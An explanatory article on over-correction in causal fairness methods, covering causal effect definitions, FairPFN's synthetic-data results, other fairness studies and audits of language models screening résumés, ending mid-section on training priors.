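# Over-correction in causal fairness methods: when removing a protected attribute's effect reverses it

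## What does it mean to remove a protected attribute's effect, and when has too much been removed?

Causal fairness is a branch of machine learning research that tries to keep characteristics such as race or sex from affecting predictions about people, such as who will repay a loan, do well in a job or commit another crime. A model trained on past decisions will usually reproduce any advantage those decisions gave to one group, so a causal fairness method estimates that advantage and removes it. If the estimate is too low, the favoured group keeps part of its advantage. Over-correction happens when the method removes too much, so that the other group gains the advantage.

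*Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) defines protected attributes as features that mark out groups which have historically had different levels of privilege but should receive equal treatment. Race and sex are examples. Below, A is the protected attribute, with A = 1 for the group favoured in the data and A = 0 for the disfavoured group.

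### A hiring example

Suppose an employer has scored job applicants for years, and men have come out ahead. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, and suppose that two equations describe how the scores arise:

Experience = 5 + 3A + N

Score = 50 + 2 × Experience + 4A + U

Experience is in years. N is everything other than sex that affects how long a person has worked, and U is ability. Both average zero, and neither depends on A. So women average five years of experience and men eight, perhaps because women took more career breaks. Each year of experience adds two points, and recruiters add four points for men regardless of experience.

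Equations of this kind make up a structural causal model. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's general definition. Such a model has observed variables, background variables from outside the model (here N and U) with a probability distribution over them, and a function for each observed variable that states how its causes and its background term produce it. Drawing an arrow from each cause to each of its effects turns the model into a graph. Here one arrow runs directly from A to the score, and another path runs from A through experience to the score. Experience is a mediator, a variable that A influences and that in turn influences the outcome. Traag and Waltman (2022) point out in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* that several graphs are typically compatible with the same data. The equations are therefore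 a theory about the scores, and an analyst cannot derive them from the data alone.

An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Setting A to 1 for everybody gives a mean experience of eight years and a mean score of 70, while setting it to 0 gives a mean experience of five years and a mean score of 60.

A counterfactual applies the same operation to a particular person whose data the analyst has. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard three steps. For a woman with six years of experience and a score of 66, the first step, abduction, works out her background terms from these data, giving N = 1 and U = 66 − 50 − 12 = 4. The second, action, sets A to 1. The third, prediction, runs the equations again with N and U unchanged. As a man with the same ability, she would have had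 nine years of experience and a score of 76, ten points higher.

Nobody can run this experiment, and some scholars doubt that it makes sense. Traag and Waltman cite the statistician Paul Holland, who argued that race has no causal effect because there is "no causation without manipulation". They reply that it is enough to ask a hypothetical question, such as what would have happened if this man had been a woman, but they admit that it is unclear what else should change in the hypothetical, such as clothing or hairstyle. In practice, whoever builds the model settles this by assuming that only the variables with an arrow coming from A change.

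### The average treatment effect

The usual summary of such comparisons is the average treatment effect, or ATE. It is the mean change in a quantity when an intervention sets A to 1 rather than 0 and everything A influences changes with it:

ATE(Y) = E[Y(A←1)] − E[Y(A←0)]

E[ ] is the mean over the population, and Y(A←1) is the value Y takes under the intervention A = 1.

The formula applies equally well to two different quantities, and over-correction is a relation between the two results. With the outcome recorded in the data as Y, it gives the base effect, which in the hiring example is 70 − 60 = +10. With a model's prediction Ŷ in place of Y, it gives the prediction effect:

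ATE(Ŷ) = E[Ŷ(A←1)] − E[Ŷ(A←0)]

The analyst computes the prediction effect by changing A, letting experience change accordingly, feeding the new values to the model and comparing the outputs. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the ATE to measure both the base effect and the prediction effect when testing a pre-trained model for causally fair prediction. A fairness method can change only the prediction effect, because the base effect belongs to the process that produced the data.

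With A coded as above, a positive effect favours the group A = 1 and a negative effect favours the group A = 0, provided that a higher outcome is better for the person. If the outcome is a predicted risk of reoffending, where lower is better, the analyst has to reverse the scale first.

Published work has no common convention for which group to code as 1 or which group's rate to subtract, so reading a minus sign in one paper by another paper's convention can make over-correction look like under-correction. Plečko and Bareinboim use 1 for men in an example about university admissions and for non-White defendants in an example about criminal risk scores. *FairMod* (2018), which describes a method for adjusting a classifier's predictions, uses 1 for the group that the law protects, such as women. The software toolkit *AI Fairness 360* (2018) subtracts the privileged group's rate of favourable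 outcomes from the unprivileged group's, so a negative number means the privileged group is still ahead.

### Total, direct, indirect and spurious effects

The ATE is a total effect because it includes every route by which A influences the outcome. The direct effect is the part that does not pass through any mediator, which in this example is the four points that recruiters add for men. The indirect effect is the part that passes through mediators, which is six points in this example, from three extra years at two points each. A spurious effect is a difference between the groups that A does not cause, as when the men who apply happen to come from a town with better schools.

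The direct effect can be stated as a legal test. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) quotes an American appeals court, which said the central question in an employment discrimination case was whether the employer would have acted in the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) turns this phrase into a calculation that sets women's sex to male but holds their job characteristics at what they would be for women. In the hiring example, a woman whose sex is set to male still has five years of experience and scores 50 + 10 + 4 = 64, compared with 60 for a woman, so the direct effect is four.

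An analyst cannot tell from the raw gap between two groups which kind of effect produced it. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men were 14 percentage points more likely to get in. In their simplified model, being male raises the chance of applying to a science department by 0.2, and applying to one raises the chance of admission by 0.7. The product is 0.14, so the whole gap comes from the choice of department. They then give a second model that produces the same gap, in which the university ignores departments and favours men by 14 points. An analyst who looked only at the gap could not tell the two models apart, even with data on more applicants.

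The distinction matters for corrections because people disagree about which causal paths a fair prediction should block. Someone who regards experience as a legitimate, explainable difference would want to remove four points from the men's scores, not ten. The definitions of base effect and prediction effect use the total effect.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues gave the field its best-known target. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for a person with characteristics X = x and A = a, the distribution of predictions would be the same had A taken any other value a′:

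P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a), for every y

This requirement applies to each individual, so it is stricter than requiring a prediction effect of zero. The average effect is zero if nobody's prediction depends on A, but it can also be zero when the predictions are unfair. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a hypothetical start-up that is 20 percentage points less likely to hire women than men among younger applicants, and 20 points less likely to hire men than women among older ones. Half the applicants are young, so the average effect of sex on hiring is zero, even though sex affects every applicant's chances.

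Kusner and colleagues also prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that A does not influence, directly or indirectly. In the hiring example, ability meets this condition, and so does N, the part of a person's experience that sex does not account for, but total years of experience does not, because sex influences it. The predictor 60 + 2N + U gives the woman in the earlier calculation 66 points and would give her the same score if she were a man.

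Employers' data do not include N and U. Robertson and colleagues note that observed inputs free of A's influence seldom exist in practice. An analyst must therefore infer these background terms from an assumed causal model, and if the model overstates or understates A's influence, the correction will be too large or too small.

### Why leaving out the attribute does not remove its effect

Deleting the column for sex and training on what remains would be far easier. Kusner and colleagues discuss this policy, usually called fairness through unawareness. Its weakness is that other inputs contain information about the protected attribute. For example, an insurer with no record of race may still know an applicant's address. Waller and colleagues call this a proxy attribute, an unprotected feature that corresponds to a protected one.

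In the hiring example, deleting the column for sex leaves a prediction effect of nine points, against a base effect of ten. Removing only the direct effect of four points would leave the indirect effect of six. The men's four-point bonus stays in the training scores, however, and men have three more years of experience on average, so a regression without the column attributes part of the bonus to experience. With equal numbers of men and women and a variance of 0.75 in N, the weight on a year of experience rises from two points to three, so the three-year difference produces an effect of nine points.

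Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, derive the same result for loans. In their hypothetical example, clerks give White applicants a lower interest rate and ignore where applicants live. A model trained on those decisions without the race column uses zip code instead, with a weight proportional to the correlation between zip code and race.

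Deleting a protected attribute from a model's inputs can even create an effect where none existed. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices on car colour alone overcharges that group. In a linear model, adding race to the inputs fixes this, because the regression can then separate the two reasons for owning a red car.

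Recent hiring experiments suggest that résumés can still reveal ethnicity and gender after names are removed. Many public employers routinely remove names, gender and nationality from résumés, believing that this prevents inferences about ethnicity (*Beyond the Name*, 2026). In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of belief on 18 large language models. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Although the résumés had no names, the models tested for recognition identified ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with scores of 0.911 to 0.980 (1 is perfect). The models' hiring choices also favoured the markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, although the qualifications were identical. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped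 markers, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less. Still, a single line can reveal much of the information about ethnicity, since one model's ethnicity score fell from 0.972 to 0.130 when the researchers removed the languages.

### When too much has been removed

Deleting the protected attribute does not remove its effect, so a method has to subtract the right amount instead. Suppose a woman and a man are equally able applicants, average in every respect apart from sex and its consequences, and she scores 60 while he scores 70. The simplest correction lowers every man's score (A = 1) by a fixed amount.

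| Points subtracted when A = 1 | Prediction, A = 0 | Prediction, A = 1 | Prediction effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 | +10 | No correction |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | +4 | Under-correction |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 0 | Effect removed |
| 13 | 60 | 57 | −3 | Over-correction |

A method under-corrects if the prediction effect still has the same sign as the base effect after correction, and over-corrects if it has the opposite sign. If the two applicants compete for one job, subtracting six points leaves an effect of +4, and the man gets the job. Subtracting 13 leaves an effect of −3, which is smaller in size, but now the woman gets the job, though neither applicant has changed.

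Over-correction in this sense is measured from two numbers and a causal model, so people who disagree about justice can agree that it has occurred. Reverse discrimination is a further claim, that members of the previously favoured group are unjustifiably disadvantaged. Traag and Waltman define bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and they hold that whether an effect is justified is an ethical question that data cannot settle. Whether a correction is justified is also an ethical question. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) observes that people who do not believe the original data were biased may see any compensating adjustment as reverse discrimination. On that view, subtracting six points already wrongs the man, even though he remains four points ahead.

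Technical authors often ignore the difference. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) calls any negative value of statistical parity "reverse discrimination". Statistical parity is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and it involves neither a causal model nor a judgement about what anyone deserves. Grabowicz and colleagues use the term for a model's measured behaviour. In synthetic data that contained no discrimination, they found that two correction methods gave the protected attribute a direct influence on the model's predictions to cancel its correlation with another, possibly legitimate, input.

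Robertson and colleagues describe negative prediction effects as "positive discrimination" in their text and as "over-correcting" in a caption, and "overshoot" is a common informal synonym. "Positive discrimination" is the most likely to mislead, since in British usage it also means a deliberate policy of preferring a disadvantaged group, but a model can over-correct without anyone intending it.

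## What have experiments found?

The most direct evidence on over-correction comes from Robertson and colleagues. In a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, they tested their model FairPFN on hundreds of synthetic datasets and sorted the results by the size of the base effect. Several other studies have found corrections that reversed a disparity, but most measured gaps between groups, which can have causes other than the protected attribute.

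### How FairPFN works

FairPFN is a prior-data fitted network, or PFN. A PFN is a transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) trained on many synthetic datasets so that it can predict on a new dataset without further training. The user supplies a table of past cases, marks the protected attribute's column, and gets predictions for new cases in a single pass. TabPFN, an older model, predicts in the same way but has no fairness step. Unlike the method of Kusner and colleagues, FairPFN doesn't require the user to supply a causal model.

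The training data come from random structural causal models. Each is a small neural network whose layers compute their variables from the layer before:

next layer = z(P · Wᵀx + ε)

x holds the values in the current layer, and W holds random weights. P is a mask that deletes some of the connections, ε is random noise, and z is either a simple non-linear function or no transformation. A is a binary variable in the first layer, so nothing else in the model causes it. The features come from later layers, and the outcome comes from the last layer, where a random threshold turns it into yes or no.

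Each synthetic dataset has two sets of outcomes. Running the network unchanged gives the biased outcomes, which include the influence of the protected attribute A. Setting the weights on all arrows leaving A to zero and rerunning the network with the same noise gives the "fair" outcomes. During training, FairPFN receives some rows with their biased outcomes and predicts the outcomes of the remaining rows. The training procedure scores those predictions against the fair outcomes, so FairPFN learns to make fair predictions from biased data.

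In the hiring example, cutting the arrows from A leaves Experience = 5 + N and Score = 60 + 2N + U. This score is the counterfactually fair predictor from before. Suppose the employer interviews everyone who scores above 65. A man with average ability and average experience for a man scores 70, so his biased label is yes. With the arrows cut, he scores 60, so his fair label is no.

Robertson and colleagues trained FairPFN on about 1.5 million such causal mechanisms, which took about three days on one graphics card. In theory, a network trained this way approximates an average over all the causal models that could have produced the user's data:

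p(y_f | x_b, D_b) ∝ ∫ p(y_f | x_b, φ) p(D_b | φ) p(φ) dφ

In this formula, y_f is the fair outcome, x_b is a person's recorded features, D_b is the user's dataset and φ is a candidate causal model. A candidate gets more weight if it was common in training, p(φ), and if it explains the dataset well, p(D_b | φ). When several candidates explain the data about equally well, FairPFN blends their predictions. It outputs only the final predictions, so a user cannot see how large an effect it has inferred and removed.

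### The synthetic tests

Nobody knows the true base effect in a real dataset, so Robertson and colleagues first used data they had generated themselves. They wrote six causal "case studies":

| Case study | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Biased | A is the only named cause behind the outcome, and the rest is noise |
| Direct-Effect | Removing an effect that passes through no mediator |
| Indirect-Effect | Removing an effect that passes through a mediator |
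| Fair Observable | Using a recorded feature that A does not influence |
| Fair Unobservable | Inferring an unrecorded cause that A does not influence |
| Fair Additive Noise | Inferring the part of each feature that A does not explain |

The researchers generated 100 datasets for each of six case studies, varying the strength of the protected attribute A's influence, the amount of noise and the number of rows (from 100 to 10,000). Because they had written the equations that generated the data, they could change A in every dataset and calculate its effects exactly.

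The experiments compared FairPFN with several other approaches. The "Unfair" baseline predicts from all features, including the protected attribute A. It is FairPFN with a column of random noise supplied as the protected attribute, which turns it into an ordinary classifier. The "Unaware" baseline makes each prediction twice, once with A switched and the other features unchanged, and averages the two, so it addresses only A's direct effect. A "counterfactual average" baseline also changes the features that A influences before averaging, and another baseline follows Kusner and colleagues in using only information that A does not influence. Both of these need causal knowledge that FairPFN does not get, and in the synthetic tests they had the true values. Exponentiated gradient reduction (EGR), an established method, trains a classifier under a group-fairness constraint. Of two trivial baselines,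 one guesses at random and the other always predicts the majority outcome.

FairPFN had an average rank of 1.88 at removing the protected attribute's effect among the four methods without causal knowledge. It lost only on the Direct-Effect data, where the Unaware baseline is the ideal strategy. Against a wider field of seven, its average rank was 3.0. On 40% of the 600 datasets, no other method had a better combination of fairness and accuracy. Its predictions were close to those of the counterfactual average, with a mean difference of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.06.

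These summaries can hide over-correction. The fairness-accuracy comparison uses the absolute size of the prediction effect, so −0.05 scores the same as +0.05. The mean difference over all the datasets can also be zero despite systematic errors in some of them.

### Over-correction where the base effect was large

Robertson and colleagues then sorted the datasets into fifths by base effect. The uncorrected model's prediction effect rose in a straight line from the lowest fifth to the highest. FairPFN's stayed stable, which means that it removed more where there was more to remove. In the top fifth, however, it tended more towards negative prediction effects in four of the six case studies, namely Biased, Direct-Effect, Fair Unobservable and Fair Additive Noise. In those datasets it had over-corrected. (The appendix calls the last two Level-Two and Level-Three, names that Robertson and colleagues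 had used in a 2024 workshop version.)

The evidence for this is one figure, its caption, and two sentences in an appendix. Robertson and colleagues do not state how many datasets FairPFN over-corrected, or by how much on average. They write in the caption that it happens "sometimes". If they divided the datasets into fifths within each case study, each top fifth contains only about 20 datasets. They also did not test any explanation for the pattern.

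The FairPFN researchers could have checked whether the negative values came from datasets with few rows. FairPFN's worst errors on the synthetic data reach 0.2 in either direction, a shift of 20 percentage points in the average prediction, and the researchers trace these mainly to datasets with fewer than 250 rows. They drew dataset sizes on a logarithmic scale, so about a fifth of the datasets were that small. A group of 20 datasets should include about four this small, enough to produce some of the negative values.

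It is unknown whether they did, because Robertson and colleagues sorted the datasets by base effect, by noise and by size, but never by two of these at once. An employer with 5,000 past applicants and a large gap between men and women therefore cannot tell from the paper whether to expect over-correction. The pre-trained model is public, so anyone could sort by base effect and size together without training a new model.

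FairPFN can also under-correct. It assumes that there is only one protected attribute and that nothing else in the causal model causes it. When Robertson and colleagues broke either assumption, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier and left the attribute's effect in place. Neither more noise nor more complicated causal graphs noticeably changed its fairness, although its accuracy fell as the graphs grew.

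### FairPFN on real data

Robertson and colleagues also used two standard datasets with race as the protected attribute. Law School covers about 30,000 applicants to American law schools and is used to predict their first-year performance. Adult covers nearly 50,000 people in the 1994 US census and is used to predict whether they earn at least $50,000. For each dataset, they assumed a causal graph, fitted a model to every arrow and used these models to estimate what would change if a person's race were different. The accuracy of the effects they report therefore depends on the accuracy of the assumed graphs.

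FairPFN's average prediction effect was below 0.01 on both datasets. This is a good result, but it gives little evidence about how FairPFN performs when the base effect is large. In the workshop version, the uncorrected model's effect on Adult was only 0.03, so there was little to remove.

An average near zero can also hide large effects on individuals, so Robertson and colleagues measured how far each person's prediction moved when race changed. On Law School, the largest change was below 0.05. On Adult, the main text puts the largest change below 0.2, but an appendix caption gives a maximum of 0.75 and a mean of 0.01, and the paper does not explain the difference. If 0.75 is right, changing race would move at least one person's predicted chance of a high income by 75 percentage points, even though the model's average effect is almost zero. Both maximums for Adult are absolute values, so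 neither shows which group the remaining errors favour.

On the Law School data, FairPFN reduced the influence of race, but its predictions were more closely correlated with sex than the uncorrected model's. A separate test confirmed that FairPFN does not remove the effects of protected attributes the user hasn't marked.

### Reversals under other fairness methods

Corrections past zero are also common among older methods. Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, tested 18 variants of 13 fairness methods on three datasets: Adult, this time with sex as the protected attribute; COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants, with race; and German, which covers loan applicants, with sex. Some of the methods alter the training data, for example by resampling it until sex and income are no longer related. Others add a fairness constraint to the training. A third type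 adjusts a finished model's predictions, for example by changing borderline decisions until both groups get favourable ones equally often.

Many of these methods produced what Islam and colleagues call "reverse" discrimination, in which the previously disadvantaged group comes out ahead on some measure. They add that the effects were generally small.

Of the five measures they used, however, only the total effect is causal, and it is the same quantity as the prediction effect. Another compares how often each group gets a favourable prediction. Two more compare how often the model is right about each group, one among people whose true outcome is favourable and the other among people whose true outcome is unfavourable. The last is a count of the people whose prediction changes when A alone changes, so it cannot show a reversal. Islam and colleagues do not separate reversals in the total effect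 from reversals in group gaps in their discussion. The study therefore shows that fairness methods often overshoot on some measure, but not how many of them over-correct in the causal sense.

Islam and colleagues show that closing a group gap can make the causal effect worse. The methods that use causal reasoning improved the total effect on all three datasets. The other methods behaved unpredictably and often worsened it, particularly the direct effect. In the Adult dataset, most of sex's influence on income passes through mediators such as occupation and working hours. A method that equalises the two groups' rates without changing those differences may have to favour women directly to make up for them. Grabowicz and colleagues found this mechanism in synthetic data, and it would fit the Adult results. However, Islam and colleagues score only the absolute size of the total effect, so their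 scores alone cannot confirm it.

Islam and colleagues also compared methods on the Adult dataset, in which 32% of men but only 11% of women have high incomes. Methods that equalise favourable predictions lost much more accuracy than methods that equalise error rates, which were already nearly equal in the uncorrected model. They suggest that a larger gap forces a method to move its decision boundary further, but they did not examine whether larger moves were also more likely to reverse the gap.

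A much larger reversal appears in *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues, 2022). Many fairness methods convert people's data into a form that no human can read. Cerrato and colleagues' models instead keep the original features and show how much the correction adds to or subtracts from each one. One of these models, FairNF, is designed to transform everyone's features as if all the people belonged to the same group. If it did this perfectly, both groups would have the same average after correction.

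They applied three models to data on American law students, with ethnicity as the protected attribute, and looked at what happened to scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test:

| | Privileged group's mean LSAT | Unprivileged group's mean LSAT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 37.7 | 28.9 | +8.8 |
| After IntDELTR | 37.3 | 32.1 | +5.2 |
| After IntAdvDR | 33.1 | 30.9 | +2.2 |
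| After FairNF | 39.9 | 50.6 | −10.7 |

Closing the gap required a relative gain of 8.8 points for the unprivileged group. FairNF produced a relative gain of 19.5 points, which reversed the gap and left it larger than before. The other two models narrowed the gap without closing it.

However, this is a gap between groups in an input, and no causal model shows how much of the original 8.8-point gap was caused by ethnicity. A reversed gap in the input also doesn't guarantee a reversed gap in the predictions, because FairNF processes the corrected features further before it ranks the students. Its final rankings were consistently fair by the measures Cerrato and colleagues used, one of which also penalises rankings that put too many members of the protected group near the top.

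Cerrato and colleagues also found that overshooting was not the typical failure. They report results for one feature in each of 18 combinations of model and dataset. The correction narrowed the gap in eight combinations, widened it in eight (once by a negligible amount), and reversed it in two. One of the reversals, in defendants' prior crimes, left a difference of just 0.02. Simpler models, which do little further processing after the correction, made more intuitive changes. The researchers suggest limiting how large a correction can be.

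### Fair tabular models since FairPFN

Three more recent studies examine fairness in models of the same type as FairPFN, and one tests FairPFN itself. None repeats the comparison by base effect.

In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) ran the public version of FairPFN on 120 prediction tasks from American census surveys, covering every combination of five outcomes (such as income and employment), three protected attributes and eight states. On average, the two groups' rates of positive predictions differed by 4.3 percentage points under FairPFN and by 12.1 under a recent version of TabPFN that has no fairness step. But FairPFN was the worst of the models at ranking people correctly, scoring 0.695, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kenfack and colleagues note that it was built to remove causal effects, not to match the labels in real data,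 so some loss was to be expected.

The reported gaps are absolute, so a task in which FairPFN left men 4 points ahead counts the same as one in which it put women 4 points ahead. Some of the 4.3 points could therefore come from reversals. The eight states were chosen to cover a range of bias levels, so the existing data could show whether large gaps reverse more often if the tasks were sorted by their original gap and the signs were kept. This would still test only group gaps, because the causal effects in the surveys are unknown.

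FairTFM learns to predict the outcome while hiding the protected attribute from its internal representation, with a setting called λ controlling the strength of this correction. As λ rose from 0.7 to 25, the average absolute difference in positive prediction rates between groups fell from 7.7 to 5.9 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 68.8%. A stronger correction might overshoot on some tasks, but these results can't reveal it because absolute differences don't show which group is favored.

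The other two studies did not test FairPFN. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) tested whether pre-training on synthetic data from causal models is enough to make TabPFN fairer than conventional models. The improvements were moderate and inconsistent. For example, when they removed 70% of the women with long working hours from the Adult training data, the average gap in TabPFN's positive predictions was 23 points, compared with 16 for an unbiased sample of the same size. This experiment could not have produced over-correction because it applied no correction, but it suggests that causal pre-training alone is not enough and that FairPFN's fairness comes from its special training labels.

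*Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) applied corrections by changing the examples that a model receives before it predicts. The most successful approach kept only examples of people whose protected attribute was hard to guess from their other data. It reduced gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy, but the study did not measure causal effects.

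### Language models that screen résumés

Language models used in hiring are easier to test, because researchers can change the name on a résumé and keep everything else the same. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this with 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They built 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model had to say yes or no to giving a candidate a phone interview.

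The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, answered yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. Large American employers similarly favoured White names, by 1.6 points, in the field experiment that Gao and colleagues used as their template. Of the 13 later models, none significantly favoured White names and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points. Seven of those nine results remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

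Gender showed the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models tested favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points.

These are direct causal effects, since only the name differed. They leave out any advantage a group has through experience or education, so a model that slightly favours Black names could still reject more Black applicants in practice.

The sign is what over-correction would look like, with human recruiters' preference as the base effect. But over-correction also requires a fairness method that caused the change, and the audit does not identify one. Gao and colleagues suggest alignment training, in which developers train a finished language model further to behave as they want. They did not test this. A proper test would compare the same model before and after that training, whereas they compared different models, only one of which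 dates from before 2024. Two model families show how much else may matter:

| Model | Released | Gap in favour of White names (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |

The results for the OpenAI models are consistent with developers over-correcting at first and then fixing it. The two Llama models came out four months apart, and the smaller one had by far the larger gap, so model size may matter as much as release date.

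Comparing pairs of names also cannot show whether a model raises one group's ratings or lowers the other's. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) addresses this by comparing each named résumé with a copy that has no name. A version of ChatGPT rated an underqualified résumé higher only when it had a Black-coded name, and a version of DeepSeek rated a résumé for a human resources job higher only when it had a female-coded name. Both results look like bonuses for historically disfavoured groups. Other models reacted to names in general. A version of Gemini rated an underqualified résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name, and a version of Claude rated two stronger résumés higher with a name from any of these groups.

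The direction may also depend on how a résumé signals identity. In the Singapore experiment by Tan and colleagues, which used languages and hobbies instead of names, language models favoured the markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. The two experiments differ in country, models and task, so they do not contradict each other. But a model that favours women or minorities when a résumé includes a name may not do so when it has to infer gender or ethnicity from languages or hobbies.

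## Why would a correction overshoot when the original effect is large?

FairPFN over-corrected mainly in the datasets with the largest base effects, and nobody has established why. Several kinds of error can make a correction overshoot, but only some of them grow with the base effect.

### How a prediction effect becomes negative

A protected attribute can reach a prediction by two routes. It changes the features that it influences, and the model may also take the attribute itself as an input. If f(X, A) is the prediction for someone with features X and protected attribute A, the prediction effect splits into two parts:

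ATE(Ŷ) = E[f(X(A←1), 0) − f(X(A←0), 0)] + E[f(X(A←1), 1) − f(X(A←1), 0)]

The first part is the carried effect, which comes through the features. They change as they would if A changed, but the input for A stays at 0. The second part is the offset, in which the features stay fixed and only the input for A changes.

In the hiring example, an employer could predict scores with the formula 50 + 2 × Experience − 6A. Men have three more years of experience on average, so the carried effect is +6. The offset of −6 cancels it, so the prediction effect is zero. If the employer sets the offset at −7, men's predicted scores average one point lower than women's.

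An uncorrected model would have an offset of +4, the recruiters' bonus for men. The correction therefore has to move the offset by ten points, the whole base effect, and it over-corrects if it moves it further.

A model that ignores A has no offset, so it can over-correct only through its weights on the features, for example by subtracting points for experience or giving extra weight to a feature on which women score higher. FairPFN uses A as an input for both past and new cases, so it can apply an offset. In the Direct-Effect case study, A influences none of the features, so the carried effect is zero and a model that ignored A when predicting would have had no prediction effect. The negative effects that Robertson and colleagues found there must therefore have come from the offset.

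### Errors in proportion to the effect

Suppose that a method removes k times the base effect b. What remains is

b − kb = b(1 − k)

If a correction subtracts 1.1 times the original effect, an effect of 0.2 becomes −0.02 and an effect of 2 becomes −0.2. The correction overshoots by 10% in both cases, but the second reversal is ten times larger.

Double counting can cause such an error. An employer might first replace each applicant's years of experience with N, the part that sex does not account for. This removes the six-point indirect effect. If the employer then subtracts the full ten-point base effect from every man's score, the two steps together remove 16 points, leaving an effect of −6. Here k is 1.6. If all the effects were twice as large, the same two steps would leave −12.

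A constant k above 1 reverses small effects as well as large ones, but random variation can hide the small reversals. Suppose k = 1.1 and the remaining effect varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a base effect of 0.1, the remaining effect averages −0.01 and is negative in 58% of datasets. With a base effect of 0.5, it averages −0.05 and is negative in 84%.

A proportional error would produce a gradual downward slope across the five groups into which Robertson and colleagues sorted their datasets. A shallow slope would be hard to distinguish from the pattern they describe, so their description neither supports nor rules out a proportional error.

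### Noise

A method has to estimate the protected attribute's effect from a limited number of cases. If the true effect is b and the method removes b + e, where e is a random error that averages zero, an effect of −e remains. The error is as likely to be positive as negative, so an unbiased correction overshoots in about half of all datasets, and a single overshoot is weak evidence that a method is faulty.

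The likely size of the overshoot depends on the number of rows. If a dataset of n rows is split into two equal groups and about half the outcomes are favourable, the difference between the groups' rates of favourable outcomes has a standard error of roughly 1/√n. This is 0.1 for 100 rows, 0.06 for 250 and 0.01 for 10,000. FairPFN's worst errors, which came mostly from small datasets, were about 0.2, or two standard errors at 100 rows. Errors of this size are about what chance would produce, though the comparison is rough because FairPFN does more than subtract one rate from another.

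Noise of a constant size would cause as many overshoots in the middle fifth of the datasets as in the top fifth. Noise can explain the pattern only if it grows with the base effect. It might do so because Robertson and colleagues turned each synthetic outcome into a yes or no by splitting it at its mean. Suppose the groups are equally large and A shifts the underlying outcome by four standard deviations. About 98% of the favoured group then get a yes, compared with 2% of the other group. In a dataset of 250 rows, only about three people in each group get a different outcome from the rest of their group. The data then contain little information about which features matter among people with the same A, and a model needs that information to predict the fair outcome.

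This loss of information would make errors larger in both directions. It could explain some of the large negative values in the top fifth, but it would not by itself pull the average below zero.

### Choosing the cases that look worst

People are more likely to correct a disparity that looks large. Some disparities look large because chance has exaggerated them, and a correction that removes the full estimated effect will then remove more than the true effect.

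Suppose that true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ, that estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of σ, and that both follow a normal distribution. The expected true effect, given an estimate b̂, is

E[b | b̂] = r × b̂, where r = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ and σ are both 0.1, then r is one half, and an estimate of 0.2 implies an expected true effect of 0.1. Removing the full 0.2 leaves −0.1 on average. Removing an estimated 0.4 would leave −0.2 on average, so the expected overshoot grows with the estimate.

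Not every such correction overshoots. When the estimate is 0.2, the true effect lies between 0 and 0.2 in about 84% of cases, so the correction overshoots. In about 8% the true effect is above 0.2, so some of it remains. In the other 8% the true effect is negative, and the correction makes an existing disadvantage worse.

An employer with 50 departments that corrects only the five with the widest measured gaps will probably overshoot in most of them. But this selection cannot be the main explanation for FairPFN's results, because Robertson and colleagues sorted their datasets by base effects calculated from known equations. Among datasets with the same true effect, an unbiased estimate is too high as often as it is too low.

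A milder version of the problem may remain. If each base effect is an average over the rows of one dataset, small datasets will have more extreme base effects by chance. Small datasets would then be overrepresented in the top fifth, and FairPFN makes its largest errors on them.

### A training prior that does not match the data

A statistician who knows how large effects usually are can avoid the selection problem by removing r × b̂ instead of b̂. This is called shrinkage because it pulls extreme estimates towards common values. A PFN does something similar because its training datasets act as a prior, an assumption about which causal models are likely before anyone looks at the user's data.

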